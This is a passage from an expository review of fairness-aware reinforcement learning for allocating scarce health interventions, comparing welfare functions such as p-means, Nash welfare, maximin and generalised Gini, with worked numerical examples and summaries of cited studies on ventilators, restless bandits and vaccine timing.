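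If all patients have the same chance of surviving without a ventilator, the ones who benefit most are those most likely to survive with one. Real patients differ in both chances, which a single probability for everyone can't capture. Suppose one patient has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with a ventilator and 70 per cent without, and another has 60 per cent with and 5 per cent without. A program that assumes both would die without one gives it to the first patient, and an average of 0.95 patients survive. Giving it to the second would raise that average to 1.3. Hospital records can't easily correct this mistake, because every patient in the data got a ventilator. Even rough estimates by doctors of each patient's chances without one would be a better test than a common probability.

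### Whether equal rates are the right target

The fairness penalty is meant to give each ethnic group ventilators at the same rate. When measures of medical need may be biased, there is a good argument for equal rates because they don't depend on those measures. Li and colleagues cite evidence that existing protocols gave fewer ventilators to Black patients and that the SOFA score may overstate how ill these patients are.

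But equal rates of treatment don't ensure equal survival. In the full data, 23.6 per cent of Black patients and 28.1 per cent of Hispanic patients died despite having ventilators. If 80 per cent of each group got one, and the recipients were typical of their group, about 61 in 100 Black patients and 58 in 100 Hispanic patients would survive. Li and colleagues report how often each group got ventilators but not how many in each group survived, so we can't tell whether the penalty made survival more equal.

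The target is also based on the mix of patients who arrive, so if members of one group are less likely to reach intensive care, or doctors are less likely to prescribe them a ventilator, the penalty does not correct for this. Of the 11,773 patients, 775 (6.6 per cent) belong to none of the four groups. Their survival counts in the reward, but the fairness penalty would be the same if the program refused all of them.

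Because the penalty depends on running totals, the program may also choose between two patients with the same medical condition partly by which group has had fewer ventilators so far. Over thousands of patients this evens out the rates, but the patient who does not get the ventilator has a serious complaint, which may have legal grounds in many places.

A hospital that wanted to protect survival directly could replace the penalty with a minimum guarantee. For example, it could require that each group, including patients outside the four categories, survive at least as often as it would under a lottery. The program could then search for the policy that saves the most lives while meeting that requirement. It would need survival estimates for each group, and those for the 479 Asian patients would be much less certain than those for the 7,509 White patients.

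## Welfare functions that give priority to the worse off

A minimum guarantee protects a group only up to the floor. Once every group is above it, a healthy year counts the same whoever gets it, and the planner may have no good reason to set the floor at 5 rather than 4. A welfare function can instead give priority to the worse off at every level, so the same gain raises the score more when it goes to a group that has less.

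### From the sum to the minimum

The *p-mean* of the outcomes v₁ to v_g of g groups is

W_p = ( (v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + v_gᵖ) / g )^(1/p)

where p is at most 1 and no outcome is negative. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so it ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the groups' outcomes. Economists call this *Nash welfare*, after John Nash's solution to the problem of how two people should divide the gains from a bargain. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the lowest outcome. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum is called *maximin*.

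These are the p-means of the healthy years gained per 100 members:

| p | P (12, 2) | Q (6, 6) | R (3, 10) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 7.00 | 6 | 6.50 | P |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6 | 6.09 | P |
| 0.5 | 5.95 | 6 | 5.99 | Q |
| 0 (product) | 4.90 | 6 | 5.48 | Q |
| −1 | 3.43 | 6 | 4.62 | Q |
| −∞ (minimum) | 2.00 | 6 | 3.00 | Q |

Q always scores 6 because both groups gain 6, while the scores of P and R fall as p falls because their gains are unequal. R scores highest when p is between about 0.511 and 0.535. At p = 0.5 the three policies are within 0.05 of each other, so a planner who favours a value near there has little reason to prefer any one of them. At the product and at lower values of p, Q is clearly ahead.

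The value of p determines how much extra weight the worse-off group gets. If one group has u and another has v, a small gain to the first counts (v/u)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to the second. With the product, a group that has half as much gets twice the weight. The equity weight based on Atkinson's ε uses the same formula, with ε = 1 − p. Asaria and colleagues cite an estimate of ε = 10.95 for the English public, which corresponds to a p of about −10 and gives the worse off much stronger priority than the product does.

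The choice of Q also depends on using gains rather than healthy lifetimes. Healthy lifetimes start at 70 years for A and 60 for B, and R raises them to 70.03 and 60.10. R then has the highest product as well as the highest minimum, and only the sum still selects P. A promise to maximise Nash welfare therefore does little to determine the choice until the health service specifies which quantities to multiply.

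The *generalised Gini function* gives priority in a different way. It sorts the groups from worst off to best off and applies weights that fall along the list:

w₁ × lowest + w₂ × next lowest + … + w_g × highest

The weights add up to 1. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* that equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the first place gives the minimum. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, each weight belongs to a position on the list rather than to a particular group, so if another group becomes the worst off, the largest weight moves to it.

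If the worse-off group has weight w and the better-off group has weight 1 − w, P scores 12 − 10w, R scores 10 − 7w and Q scores 6. P scores highest when w is below 0.6, and Q scores highest when w is above 0.6. R never scores highest, whereas Q never does when the weights are fixed to A and B regardless of which is worse off. Weights of 3/4 on the worse-off group and 1/4 on the better-off group make the function equal to the average multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index, which gives P 4.5, R 4.75 and Q 6. Unlike the Gini index alone, this score always gets worse when a better-off group loses health and nobody gains, so levelling down never improves it.

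### What the axioms rule out

Economists compare welfare functions by their *axioms*, the basic requirements each one meets. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts three. *Efficiency* means that no other policy dominates the one chosen. *Impartiality* means that swapping the outcomes of two groups doesn't change the score. *Equity* is the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. A planner can't transfer healthy years directly, but can compare two policies that differ in this way. If P gave (11, 3) instead of (12, 2), the sum would still be 14, but the product would rise from 24 to 33.

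The sum therefore fails the equity axiom. Every p-mean with a finite p below 1 satisfies it when all outcomes are positive, and so does the generalised Gini function if its weights strictly decrease. The minimum only partly satisfies it, because a transfer between two groups above the lowest doesn't change the minimum. It can also fail on efficiency, since (6, 6) and (6, 9) have the same minimum. The usual fix, *leximin*, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest groups.

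Impartiality between groups is reasonable only if the groups are of similar size. Splitting B into two halves with equal outcomes distorts the product, just as it distorted the sum of the group rates. The product becomes 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 for P, 216 for Q and 300 for R, so the best policy changes from Q to R. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, lets each group's weight equal its share of the population. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the scores return to 4.90, 6 and 5.48.

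One further axiom, which *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) calls *independence of unconcerned agents*, separates the p-means from the generalised Gini function. It requires that a comparison between two policies not depend on people whose welfare is the same under both. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains how the standard axioms lead to sums of powers or logarithms, and how adding a few more leads to the p-means with group weights.

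The generalised Gini function violates this axiom. The seasonal workers in group C gain 1 under both P and Q. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, Q scores 3.5 and P scores 2.5. If C gained 20 under both policies, P would score 7.8 and Q 7.4, so the ranking would reverse even though the choice still makes no difference to C. A planner who cares about groups' relative positions may accept this, since C is the worst-off group in the first case and the best-off in the second. If the planner cares only about how badly off each group is in absolute terms, they should use a p-mean.

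Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the product of the groups' outcomes. They propose four axioms: efficiency, impartiality, continuity and a condition on ratios. They prove that, if every state has at least four actions, only the product and functions that rank policies in the same order satisfy all four. Under the ratio condition, only the proportional change in each group's outcome matters when the planner compares two policies. Raising one group's outcome from 1 to 2 is then as good as raising another's from 10 to 20.

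An advantage of the product is that its ranking doesn't depend on the units. Dividing each group's gain by the most that group could get changed the option with the highest sum from P to R, but it divides every product by the same number, 120, so Q still has the highest product. Fan and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated game in which a program collects gold, gems and swords. A program trained on a weighted sum neglected the swords, but when they raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected the gems. A program trained on Nash welfare kept roughly the same balance in both versions.

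This is valuable when the objectives are in different units, such as survival and money, but the argument is much weaker when every group's outcome is already in healthy years. Under the ratio condition, the planner must then value one more year for a group that has 1 year as much as ten more years for a group that has 10. Some planners will find that reasonable, but those who don't can reject the axiom, and the proof then gives them no reason to use the product.

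The product also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If a policy gives one group nothing, the product is 0 however well the other groups do, so (100, 0) and (1, 0) tie. Fan and colleagues avoid this in training by adding a small constant to each outcome before taking logarithms. Nash welfare has no sensible value when a group loses health, because that group's gain is negative.

Harms such as deaths need a different formula. A program that minimised the product of deaths would prefer 0 deaths in one group and 100 in the other to 1 death in each, because 0 × 100 is less than 1 × 1. The planner can instead give priority to the group that suffers most by minimising a p-mean with p above 1. Cousins calls such a score *malfare* and shows that minimising it is generally not equivalent to maximising the welfare of some matching benefit, except when the score is the sum or the worst case. A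 planner who switches from counting deaths to counting survivors can therefore change the best policy without meaning to.

### Three ethical views

*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) connects these functions to ethical theories through a story. A demon designs a society, and an angel then forces the demon to live in it. The demon should maximize average welfare if the angel assigns it a place at random, and minimum welfare if the angel always assigns it the worst place.

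The average corresponds to *utilitarianism*, which aims at the greatest total benefit. The obvious objection is that a utilitarian would choose P, under which A gains six times as much as B. A utilitarian can reply that moving from P to Q takes more healthy years from members of A than it gives to members of B, and that belonging to A does not make the patients who lose those years less important. This reply is fair, but it is weaker if members of A already live much longer.

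Maximin draws on the political philosophy of John Rawls. Its main weakness is that it can require enormous sacrifices for almost no benefit. Killian and colleagues imagine one group that benefits greatly from each intervention and another that barely benefits. If the second group is worse off, maximin gives it every intervention, so the total benefit is far below what it could be and the outcomes are still very unequal. A defender can reply that under any other policy, the worst-off give up something so that people who already have more can gain. That reply seems right if the worst-off group would gain a lot from treatment, but it is much less convincing if treatment hardly helps them.

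The functions in between give the worse off extra but finite weight, and so express *prioritarianism*, another name for Parfit's priority view. Cousins and colleagues include the generalised Gini function here, although its weights depend on rank and Parfit's view concerns only absolute levels. Prioritarianism does not settle whether a planner should use p = 0.6 or p = −10, and critics can object to this. But anyone who cares about both the total and its distribution has to choose some rate of exchange between them, and the sum and the minimum are the two extremes. The planner can check how much the choice of p matters, or prepare a small set of policies that covers the plausible range. In the example, the planner would choose Q for every p up to 0.5.

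All three views concern individuals, but the functions here use group averages, so a very sick member of group A gets no priority for her own poor health.

### Why the past affects the best next step

The Bellman equation assumes that the best way to continue from a state is the same however the programme reached it. This is true when gains are summed, because past gains add the same amount to every option, but not when they are multiplied. Suppose the last week of a programme offers a choice between 4 more healthy years for A and 3 more for B. If A has gained 5 so far and B has gained 1, helping A gives 9 × 1 = 9 and helping B gives 5 × 4 = 20. If the past gains are reversed, helping A gives 5 × 5 = 25 and helping B gives 1 × 8 = 8. The patients' current condition may be identical in both cases, so a policy based only on the current state cannot get both choices right.

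The welfare lost by ignoring past benefits can grow with the number of groups. In an example by Fan and colleagues, one of n groups receives one unit of benefit at random, and the program must then give one unit to every group but one. A program with memory leaves out the group that has already benefited, so every group ends up with one unit and Nash welfare is 1. A program without memory leaves out that group with probability 1/n. Otherwise, some group ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0. With ten groups, the average Nash welfare without memory is 0.1.

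Their method, *Welfare Q-learning*, adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with the estimated future reward of each action in each state. In the new version, each entry Q(s, a) is a list with one estimate per group, and the program also keeps a running total of what each group has received. After c steps, it usually takes the action a that maximises

W( rewards so far + γᶜ × Q(s, a) )

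and occasionally tries a random one. After seeing the rewards r and the next state s′, it finds the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)) and updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

where α controls the size of each correction. In the two-group example, the running total of (5, 1) is what leads the program to help B.

Fan and colleagues prove that the table converges, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. The update picks a* without the running totals, so the table estimates what would happen if the program ignored those totals after its next action. They also prove that finding a policy whose average Nash welfare is arbitrarily close to the best possible is computationally intractable, because a fast method would also solve a known hard problem about dividing indivisible goods fairly.

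Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare on both the collecting game and a simulated taxi that serves several routes. A taxi trained on a weighted sum made the most trips in total but neglected difficult routes, and no set of weights made it serve every route. A simpler program that served one route for 227 steps and then switched to the next did nearly as well as Welfare Q-learning, although its designers had to search for the right interval. Learning slowed as the number of objectives grew, which would be a problem for a health service with many groups.

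### Planning with expected totals

Fan and colleagues apply the welfare function to each possible future and then average. Cousins and colleagues apply it to each group's expected total instead, which makes the best policy much easier to compute. Even then, ordinary algorithms can fail. Suppose a program gives 1 unit to either group A or group B each week, with a discount factor of 0.9, and wants to maximise the smaller of the two groups' expected totals. If it always helps A, the expected totals are 10 for A and 0 for B. An ordinary improvement step chooses this week's action assuming that the old policy continues afterwards. Helping B this week would give 9 and 1, which raises the minimum, so the new policy always helps B. The next step switches back to A, and the algorithm keeps alternating between the two. The best policy that ignores past weeks is to toss a fair coin each week, which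 gives both groups an expected total of 5.

If one group starts ahead, the coin should favor the other. If A receives 4 units before the weekly choices begin, the program should help A with a probability of about 0.28, which brings both expected totals to 6.5 units. The right policy therefore depends on the starting point, and nobody can tell whether a week's decision was fair by looking at that week alone.

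To find such policies, Cousins and colleagues plan with *occupancy measures*. The occupancy d(s, a) is the expected number of times that the program takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Each group's value is then a simple sum:

V_i = Σ d(s, a) × R_i(s, a)

where R_i is group i's reward. The occupancies must be consistent with the transition probabilities, because the program can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from another state. The planner maximises the welfare of the values V₁ to V_g under these conditions. If the welfare function is concave, as the p-means with p up to 1 and the generalised Gini function are, standard methods of convex optimisation can solve this efficiently. In each state, the policy then chooses actions in proportion to their occupancies. The method therefore replaces the step-by-step calculation with a single problem that covers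 all the states at once.

This requires the transition probabilities. For cases where the program doesn't know them, the paper proposes a learner called E⁴, which tries every action in a state many times before treating that state as known. Once it is unlikely to reach an unknown state, it outputs a policy close to the best. Letting each group explore only for its own benefit would not be enough. If a third action gave each group 2/3 of a unit, neither would try it often, although it would be better for both than the coin toss.

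The guarantee for E⁴ covers the sum, the minimum and the generalised Gini function, but not the product or any other p-mean with p from 0 up to 1. The excluded functions can change very sharply when a group has almost nothing. If A has 100 and B's true value is 0, an estimate of 0.01 for B raises the geometric mean from 0 to 1. Mandal and Gan also find that the cumulative shortfall during learning grows exponentially with the number of groups for the product, but not for the minimum or the generalised Gini function. Part of that growth arises because they measure the shortfall in units of the product, which becomes very large with many groups. More generally, *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) concludes that stricter fairness criteria take more data to learn.

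Trying every action many times is rarely acceptable when the actions are treatments, and Cousins and colleagues warn that exploration can harm some groups unfairly. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead learns from a fixed set of past records. It maximises Nash welfare or the minimum while keeping the new policy close to the decisions in the data. That limits the risk from untested actions, but it could also preserve the neglect of a group if the records contain few examples of that group getting good care.

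### Dividing scarce interventions between groups

A *restless multi-armed bandit* models a planner who manages many separate processes but can act on only a few at a time. Each process is called an arm, after the arms of slot machines, and "restless" means that it changes whether or not the planner acts on it. SAHELI uses this model for its weekly calls, with each mother as an arm.

Tu and colleagues prove that when every patient has the same dynamics and starting conditions, a policy that maximises the total outcome and treats patients interchangeably also maximises the generalised Gini function of their expected outcomes. The planner can then use the Whittle index as usual, and fairness does not reduce the total. Groups in a real programme tend to respond differently, however, and the index then favours the patients who yield the most reward per intervention.

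Killian and colleagues use an outer algorithm to divide the intervention budget between groups, and the Whittle index to choose patients within each group. To maximise the minimum, the outer algorithm uses *water-filling*, which gives one unit of budget at a time to the group with the lowest average outcome, recalculating after each unit. To maximise the product, it gives each unit to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest proportion.

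In their example, two units of budget are shared between two groups. With a budget of b, group 1's outcome is 2b + 1 and group 2's is 4(b + 1), so the outcomes start at 1 and 4. Water-filling gives both units to group 1, because its outcome after the first unit is 3, still below group 2's 4. The product rule also gives the first unit to group 1, because that triples group 1's outcome, while group 2's would only double. It gives the second unit to group 2, because that doubles group 2's outcome, while group 1's would rise only from 3 to 5.

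| Rule | Units for groups 1 and 2 | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 and 2 | (1, 12) | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Product | 1 and 1 | (3, 8) | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| Minimum | 2 and 0 | (5, 4) | 9 | 20 | 4 |

Calculating a group's best possible outcome exactly is intractable, so the algorithms use an upper bound, which assumes that a group can exceed its budget in some rounds if it stays under budget in others. Killian and colleagues prove that the bound is off by less than (N − b) × H for N patients, b interventions a round and H rounds. With 100 patients, 20 interventions and 20 rounds, this guarantees only that the error is less than 1,600, while the maximum total reward is 2,000. The proof also assumes that patients are identical. The evidence that the method works therefore comes almost entirely from simulations.

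The product rule has a bias towards small groups. Suppose one group has 40 patients and a total outcome of 40, another has 10 patients and a total of 10, and each intervention adds 0.5. The first intervention would raise either the small group's total by 5 per cent or the large group's by 1.25 per cent. With ten interventions, the rule gives all ten to the small group. Dividing each total by the group's size doesn't remove the bias, because the percentages stay the same.

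Killian and colleagues correct this by copying randomly chosen patients in the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. They divide the budget between these enlarged groups and then rescale each share by the group's real size. In the example, both groups have 40 patients after copying and get five interventions each, which rescaling changes to eight for the large group and two for the small one. The correction assumes that a group four times as large with four times the budget has about four times the outcome. They do not prove this, but it held well in their experiments. The population weights that Cousins proposes would give the same split here without any copying.

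### Results in three simulations

Killian and colleagues compared their rules with the ordinary Whittle index, using the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes to measure balance. The first simulation had 100 patients in five groups, two of which did not respond to interventions. With 20 interventions a round, maximin was 20 times more balanced than the ordinary index and the corrected product was 10 times more balanced, both with almost no loss in total reward. With 33 interventions, maximin gave many of them to the two unresponsive groups, and total reward fell. The corrected product balanced the three responsive groups and kept total reward high, while the uncorrected version gave far too many interventions to a group of only five patients.

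The second simulation modelled 200 mothers in a telephone programme, with 60 interventions a week. The mothers were in three groups that differed in how likely an intervention was to re-engage them. The fair rules were 2 to 4 times more balanced and lost at most 15 per cent of the total.

The third simulation modelled 300 people with diabetes, in six groups by age and sex, with 75 interventions a month. When the reward was healthy blood sugar alone, maximin produced outcomes 1.5 times more balanced than the ordinary index did, with practically the same total. When the reward gave equal weight to staying in the programme, they were 2.5 times more balanced. Killian and colleagues' overall summary gives outcomes 3 to 5 times more balanced across the three simulations, and diabetes policies that were 3 times more balanced and kept 90 per cent of the maximum efficiency gain. The results for individual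 settings vary far more, from 1.5 to 20 times. Such ratios can also make a small change look large, since a fall in the Gini index from 0.02 to 0.001 is a twentyfold improvement even though outcomes were already nearly equal.

In a follow-up, *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024) simulated the diabetes programme for 18 months, with patients joining gradually, and recorded each patient's health after 12 months. Maximin was nearly four times more balanced than the ordinary index, with only a slightly lower total at the same budget. But to get 200 of 300 patients to healthy blood sugar, it needed about 45 interventions a month, while the ordinary index and the corrected product needed about 30. Rules based only on current blood sugar, similar to those the programme used, needed up to 100. A service that replaced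 such rules with maximin could therefore become fairer and more effective.

In another experiment, where interventions barely helped one group, maximin committed too much to that group and the others did worse. The corrected product did about as well as the ordinary index in total and was still more balanced across groups. This is the best practical argument for using the product rather than the minimum in health programmes, because planners can rarely rule out that a treatment barely works for some group.

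Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, combine the Whittle index with a guaranteed long-run rate of completed jobs for each demographic group. Their method tracks how far each group has fallen behind its guaranteed rate and gives it more priority until it catches up. In their numerical examples, the loss in performance from this guarantee shrank as capacity grew.

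Killian and colleagues gave their algorithms the group definitions and every patient's transition probabilities in advance, so the algorithms planned but did not learn. Some of the most important probabilities were assumptions. In the model, a successful intervention raises the monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25 per cent for patients aged 30 to 44, 50 per cent for those aged 45 to 54, and 75 per cent for those aged 55 to 64. These assumptions produced a course of illness consistent with one observational study, but they also created much of the difference between age groups that the fair rules then reduced. The dropout rates came from a diabetes prevention programme that met mainly in person. In a real service, the planner would have to estimate all of these numbers for each group. If the estimates overstated a small group's health, water-filling would give that group too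 few interventions, and the predicted outcomes would still look balanced.

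## Fair on average or fair in each actual outcome

A planner who has settled on a welfare function still has to decide when to apply it, because a policy's results depend partly on chance. Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), the planner averages each group's gains over all possible futures and then applies the welfare function to those averages. Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), the planner applies the function to each future separately and then averages the scores. If G is the list of the groups' totals in one future and W is the welfare function, a policy scores

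W( E[G] ) under SER  and  E[ W(G) ] under ESR

These scores are always equal if W is a weighted sum, but if W gives priority to the worse off, switching from one score to the other can reverse a choice.

Suppose the health service draws lots between P and R, with probability 7/17 for P and 10/17 for R. Group A can then expect 12 × 7/17 + 3 × 10/17 ≈ 6.71 healthy years per 100 members. Group B can expect 2 × 7/17 + 10 × 10/17, which is also about 6.71.

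| Welfare function | Lottery under SER | Lottery under ESR | Q under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.71 | 6.71 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 6.71 | 5.24 | 6 |
| Minimum | 6.71 | 2.59 | 6 |

Under SER, the lottery beats Q on all three functions because each group's expected outcome is above 6. But the service will run either P or R, so one group will get only 2 or 3. The expected minimum is 2 × 7/17 + 3 × 10/17 ≈ 2.59, and Q is far better by that measure.

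Fan and colleagues chose ESR because, under SER, a policy can count as fair even though it is unfair every time it is run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an extreme case, in which one policy averages 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives but scores zero in every run.

Under SER, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms always rank policies in the same order, but under ESR they may not. For example, a safe policy might always give both groups 4 healthy years, while a risky one gives both groups 1 or both groups 9, with equal probability. The risky policy has the higher expected geometric mean (5 versus 4), but the safe policy has the higher expected logarithm for each group (1.39 versus 1.10). The groups are equal in every outcome, so the rankings differ only because the two measures treat risk differently. A planner who uses ESR therefore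 has to choose an attitude to risk as well as an attitude to inequality.

### When averages are good enough

The usual advice, given in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), is to use SER when a policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate, and ESR when a single run matters most. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a patient who may have only one opportunity to choose a treatment. She cares about how her own treatment turns out, so the average over many imaginary repetitions is of little use to her.

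Weng's early experiment with traffic lights is a good case for SER, because drivers who use a junction every day will experience something close to the average wait for their lane. His program applied the generalised Gini function to the expected waiting times in eight lanes. The waits became much more equal, and the overall average rose only from 420.7 to 427.1 time steps.

Counting runs can be misleading for a health service, though, because it matters more whether chance affects people separately or together. If 1,000 lapsed mothers each have an independent 0.4 chance of returning, the number who return will almost always be between 350 and 450. The group's actual result will be close to its average even if the programme runs only once, so SER and ESR will nearly agree. If a failed delivery or a new strain of a virus affects the whole group at once, the actual result can be far from the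 average, however large the group is.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) trained programs to schedule three workers on three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Harm to each worker was modelled as an S-shaped function of their total dose over 30 days. The program trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit. The program trained under SER rotated the two most skilled workers and sacrificed the least skilled one.

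This doesn't show that SER is harsher in general. On an S-shaped curve, a worker who is already far over the limit loses little from further exposure, so giving her the worst task and protecting the others can score better. A welfare function that gives priority to the worse off would not favour that. For health, the more useful lesson is that one treatment can do harm on several timescales. Mertens and colleagues mention radiotherapy, where each session can damage nearby organs but the total dose must be large enough to kill the tumour. Checking only the total could miss a dangerous session.

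### Whether a fair chance counts

Economists debated this question long before reinforcement learning. In a 1955 paper, John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences between risky prospects all obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

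If we treat the two groups as Harsanyi's individuals and their healthy years as utilities, SER and ESR with the minimum each violate one of the theorem's conditions. One axiom implies that if Q is better than both P and R, it must be better than any lottery between them. SER violates this because it ranks Q above P and R but below the lottery. ESR obeys the axiom, but it selects Q even though both groups expect more healthy years from the lottery, so it goes against their unanimous preference. Only a weighted sum avoids both problems, but no weighted sum selects Q.

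A supporter of Q can answer this argument by denying that healthy years are utilities. If each group's utility were the square root of its healthy years, the sums would be 4.88 for P, 4.90 for Q and 4.89 for R, so Q would rank first. Amartya Sen objected more generally that a utility describing someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off she is. Harsanyi's sum might then have little to do with total well-being.

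Peter Diamond attacked a different assumption in 1967. In a medical version of his example, two equally ill patients need the only ventilator, and the hospital can either give it to the first patient or toss a coin. One patient gets it either way, and society has no reason to prefer one patient to the other, so by Harsanyi's axioms the two procedures are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. He accepted that an individual might care only about final results, but thought society should also care about how it reaches them. SER with the minimum also ranks the coin toss higher, scoring it 0.5 and giving the ventilator to the first patient 0, while ESR scores both 0.

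The main reply is that people live with results, not chances. After the toss, one patient has a ventilator and the other may die, just as if there had been no coin. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve developed this view in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). They argue that a planner who knew the lottery would select P would prefer Q, and so would one who knew it would select R. The planner can work this out in advance and should therefore choose Q now. Both groups favour the lottery only because neither knows which will lose.

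This is a strong argument against drawing lots between P and R, because the service could choose an equal outcome instead. It is much weaker against the coin toss, where every possible result has the same inequality and the coin makes none of them worse. A planner can accept both points by choosing among outcomes first and using chance only to break ties.

### Lotteries for treatment

The philosopher John Broome gave a reason for such tie-breaking in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. He argued that patients with equal claims to a treatment should get equal shares of it. When the treatment can't be divided without becoming useless, an equal chance of getting it is a partial substitute.

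Ties are rare because patients usually differ in how much they would benefit. In the ventilator simulation described earlier, survival was about ten percentage points lower under a lottery than under the learned policy with a fairness penalty. Defending the lottery there means arguing that equal chances are worth the additional deaths, which is much harder than arguing that a coin toss is fairer than favouritism. A weighted lottery is a compromise, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used one in 2020 to allocate remdesivir, a scarce COVID-19 drug, giving better odds to essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

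A planner that uses a lottery must also record that the draw has taken place. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The child who loses asks for another toss, arguing that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving the treat to the other child. She refuses because he has already had his chance. A program that recalculates the best SER policy each week may keep repeating the lottery unless its state includes the earlier draw.

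### An epidemic that happens once

Chance can make outcomes unequal even without a lottery. For example, a hypothetical country with two regions can reopen early or late. If it reopens early, infection is equally likely to enter through either region, and it kills 100 people there and nobody in the other. If it reopens late, 55 people die in each region.

The expected toll under early reopening is 50 deaths in each region, so early reopening is better than late reopening under SER, whatever priority the planner gives to the worse-off region. But the epidemic will happen only once, and neither region will actually have the average of 50 deaths. Under ESR with priority for the worst-hit region, late reopening is better because the largest regional toll is 55 instead of 100.

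Ten more people also die under late reopening in every possible future. Those deaths are hard to justify by fairness alone, because dying is as bad for a person in one region as in the other. An individual-level version of ESR would rank the plan with fewer deaths higher if the people at risk were otherwise alike. Spreading deaths evenly between the regions justifies a higher total only if concentrating them does further harm, for example by overwhelming one region's hospitals or hitting people who already have the worst health.

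A planner facing a single epidemic should therefore look at the spread of possible outcomes for each group, which SER doesn't account for. The planner doesn't have to use the minimum to do this. Q also calls for caution because it produces 120 healthy years in total, fewer than the lottery between P and R, which produces either 140 or 130.

### Taking turns

A service that makes the same choice repeatedly can alternate between P and R, which is better than a lottery because no group has to gamble. If it runs P one year and R the next, A gains 12 + 3 = 15 healthy years per 100 members and B gains 2 + 10 = 12. Two years of Q give each group 12, so alternating dominates Q. Two years of P and three of R give A 33 and B 34, or 6.6 and 6.8 a year.

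Drawing lots each year would be much less reliable. Because one group can have a run of bad luck, the expected yearly average of whichever group has done worse doesn't pass 6 until the 23rd year. These figures assume that each policy produces the same gains every year.

Taking turns is harder when the gains are uncertain, because the planner can't fix the schedule in advance. The usual solution is to let the policy respond to each group's total gains so far, as Welfare Q-learning does. Researchers call these totals *accrued rewards* and often add them to the state.

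*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which an unequal split is fairer than an equal one. One user has already received 10 and the other nothing, so giving the first user 0 and the second 10 makes their totals equal, while giving each of them 5 preserves the gap.

The timing of an allocation can be unfair even when the totals are equal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, people in B may die while they wait. The paper therefore defines fairness at the end, at regular intervals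 and at every step. COVAX, the international COVID-19 vaccine programme, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

The same problem limits alternation between P and R. Alternation is fair to a group, but it is fair to the individuals in it only if they can wait for their group's turn. Members of B who die during the first year get nothing from the years in which B does better.

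### Tests of memory and randomness

Siddique and colleagues tested three related programs. The basic one uses the generalised Gini function without a memory, another adds accrued rewards to the state, and the most flexible one also chooses its actions at random, with learned probabilities. They compared these with three existing methods in three simulations, none of which involved health:

- In species conservation, the program manages sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. Both are endangered, and the objectives are their two population densities.
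- In resource gathering, it collects gold, gems and less valuable stones on a 5 × 5 grid.
- In web advertising, it decides which of seven products to advertise, or whether to show a general advertisement, and each product's sales are an objective.

In all three, welfare rose when they added the memory and again when they added randomness. They show the welfare scores in charts and give exact figures for *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that a program's policies dominate. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the reported spread.

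| Simulation | Without memory | With memory | With memory and randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species conservation (× 10⁴) | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.20 |
| Resource gathering (× 10⁵) | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 24.40 ± 2.22 |
| Web advertising (× 10⁹) | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Hypervolume rose by 31 per cent in species conservation and 44 per cent in resource gathering. The differences in web advertising are tiny compared with the spread, so they are no evidence of an improvement. Hypervolume also measures how good and varied the policies are, not how fair they are. In resource gathering, the program with both additions collected more overall, so it had the highest welfare even though its three totals were less equal.

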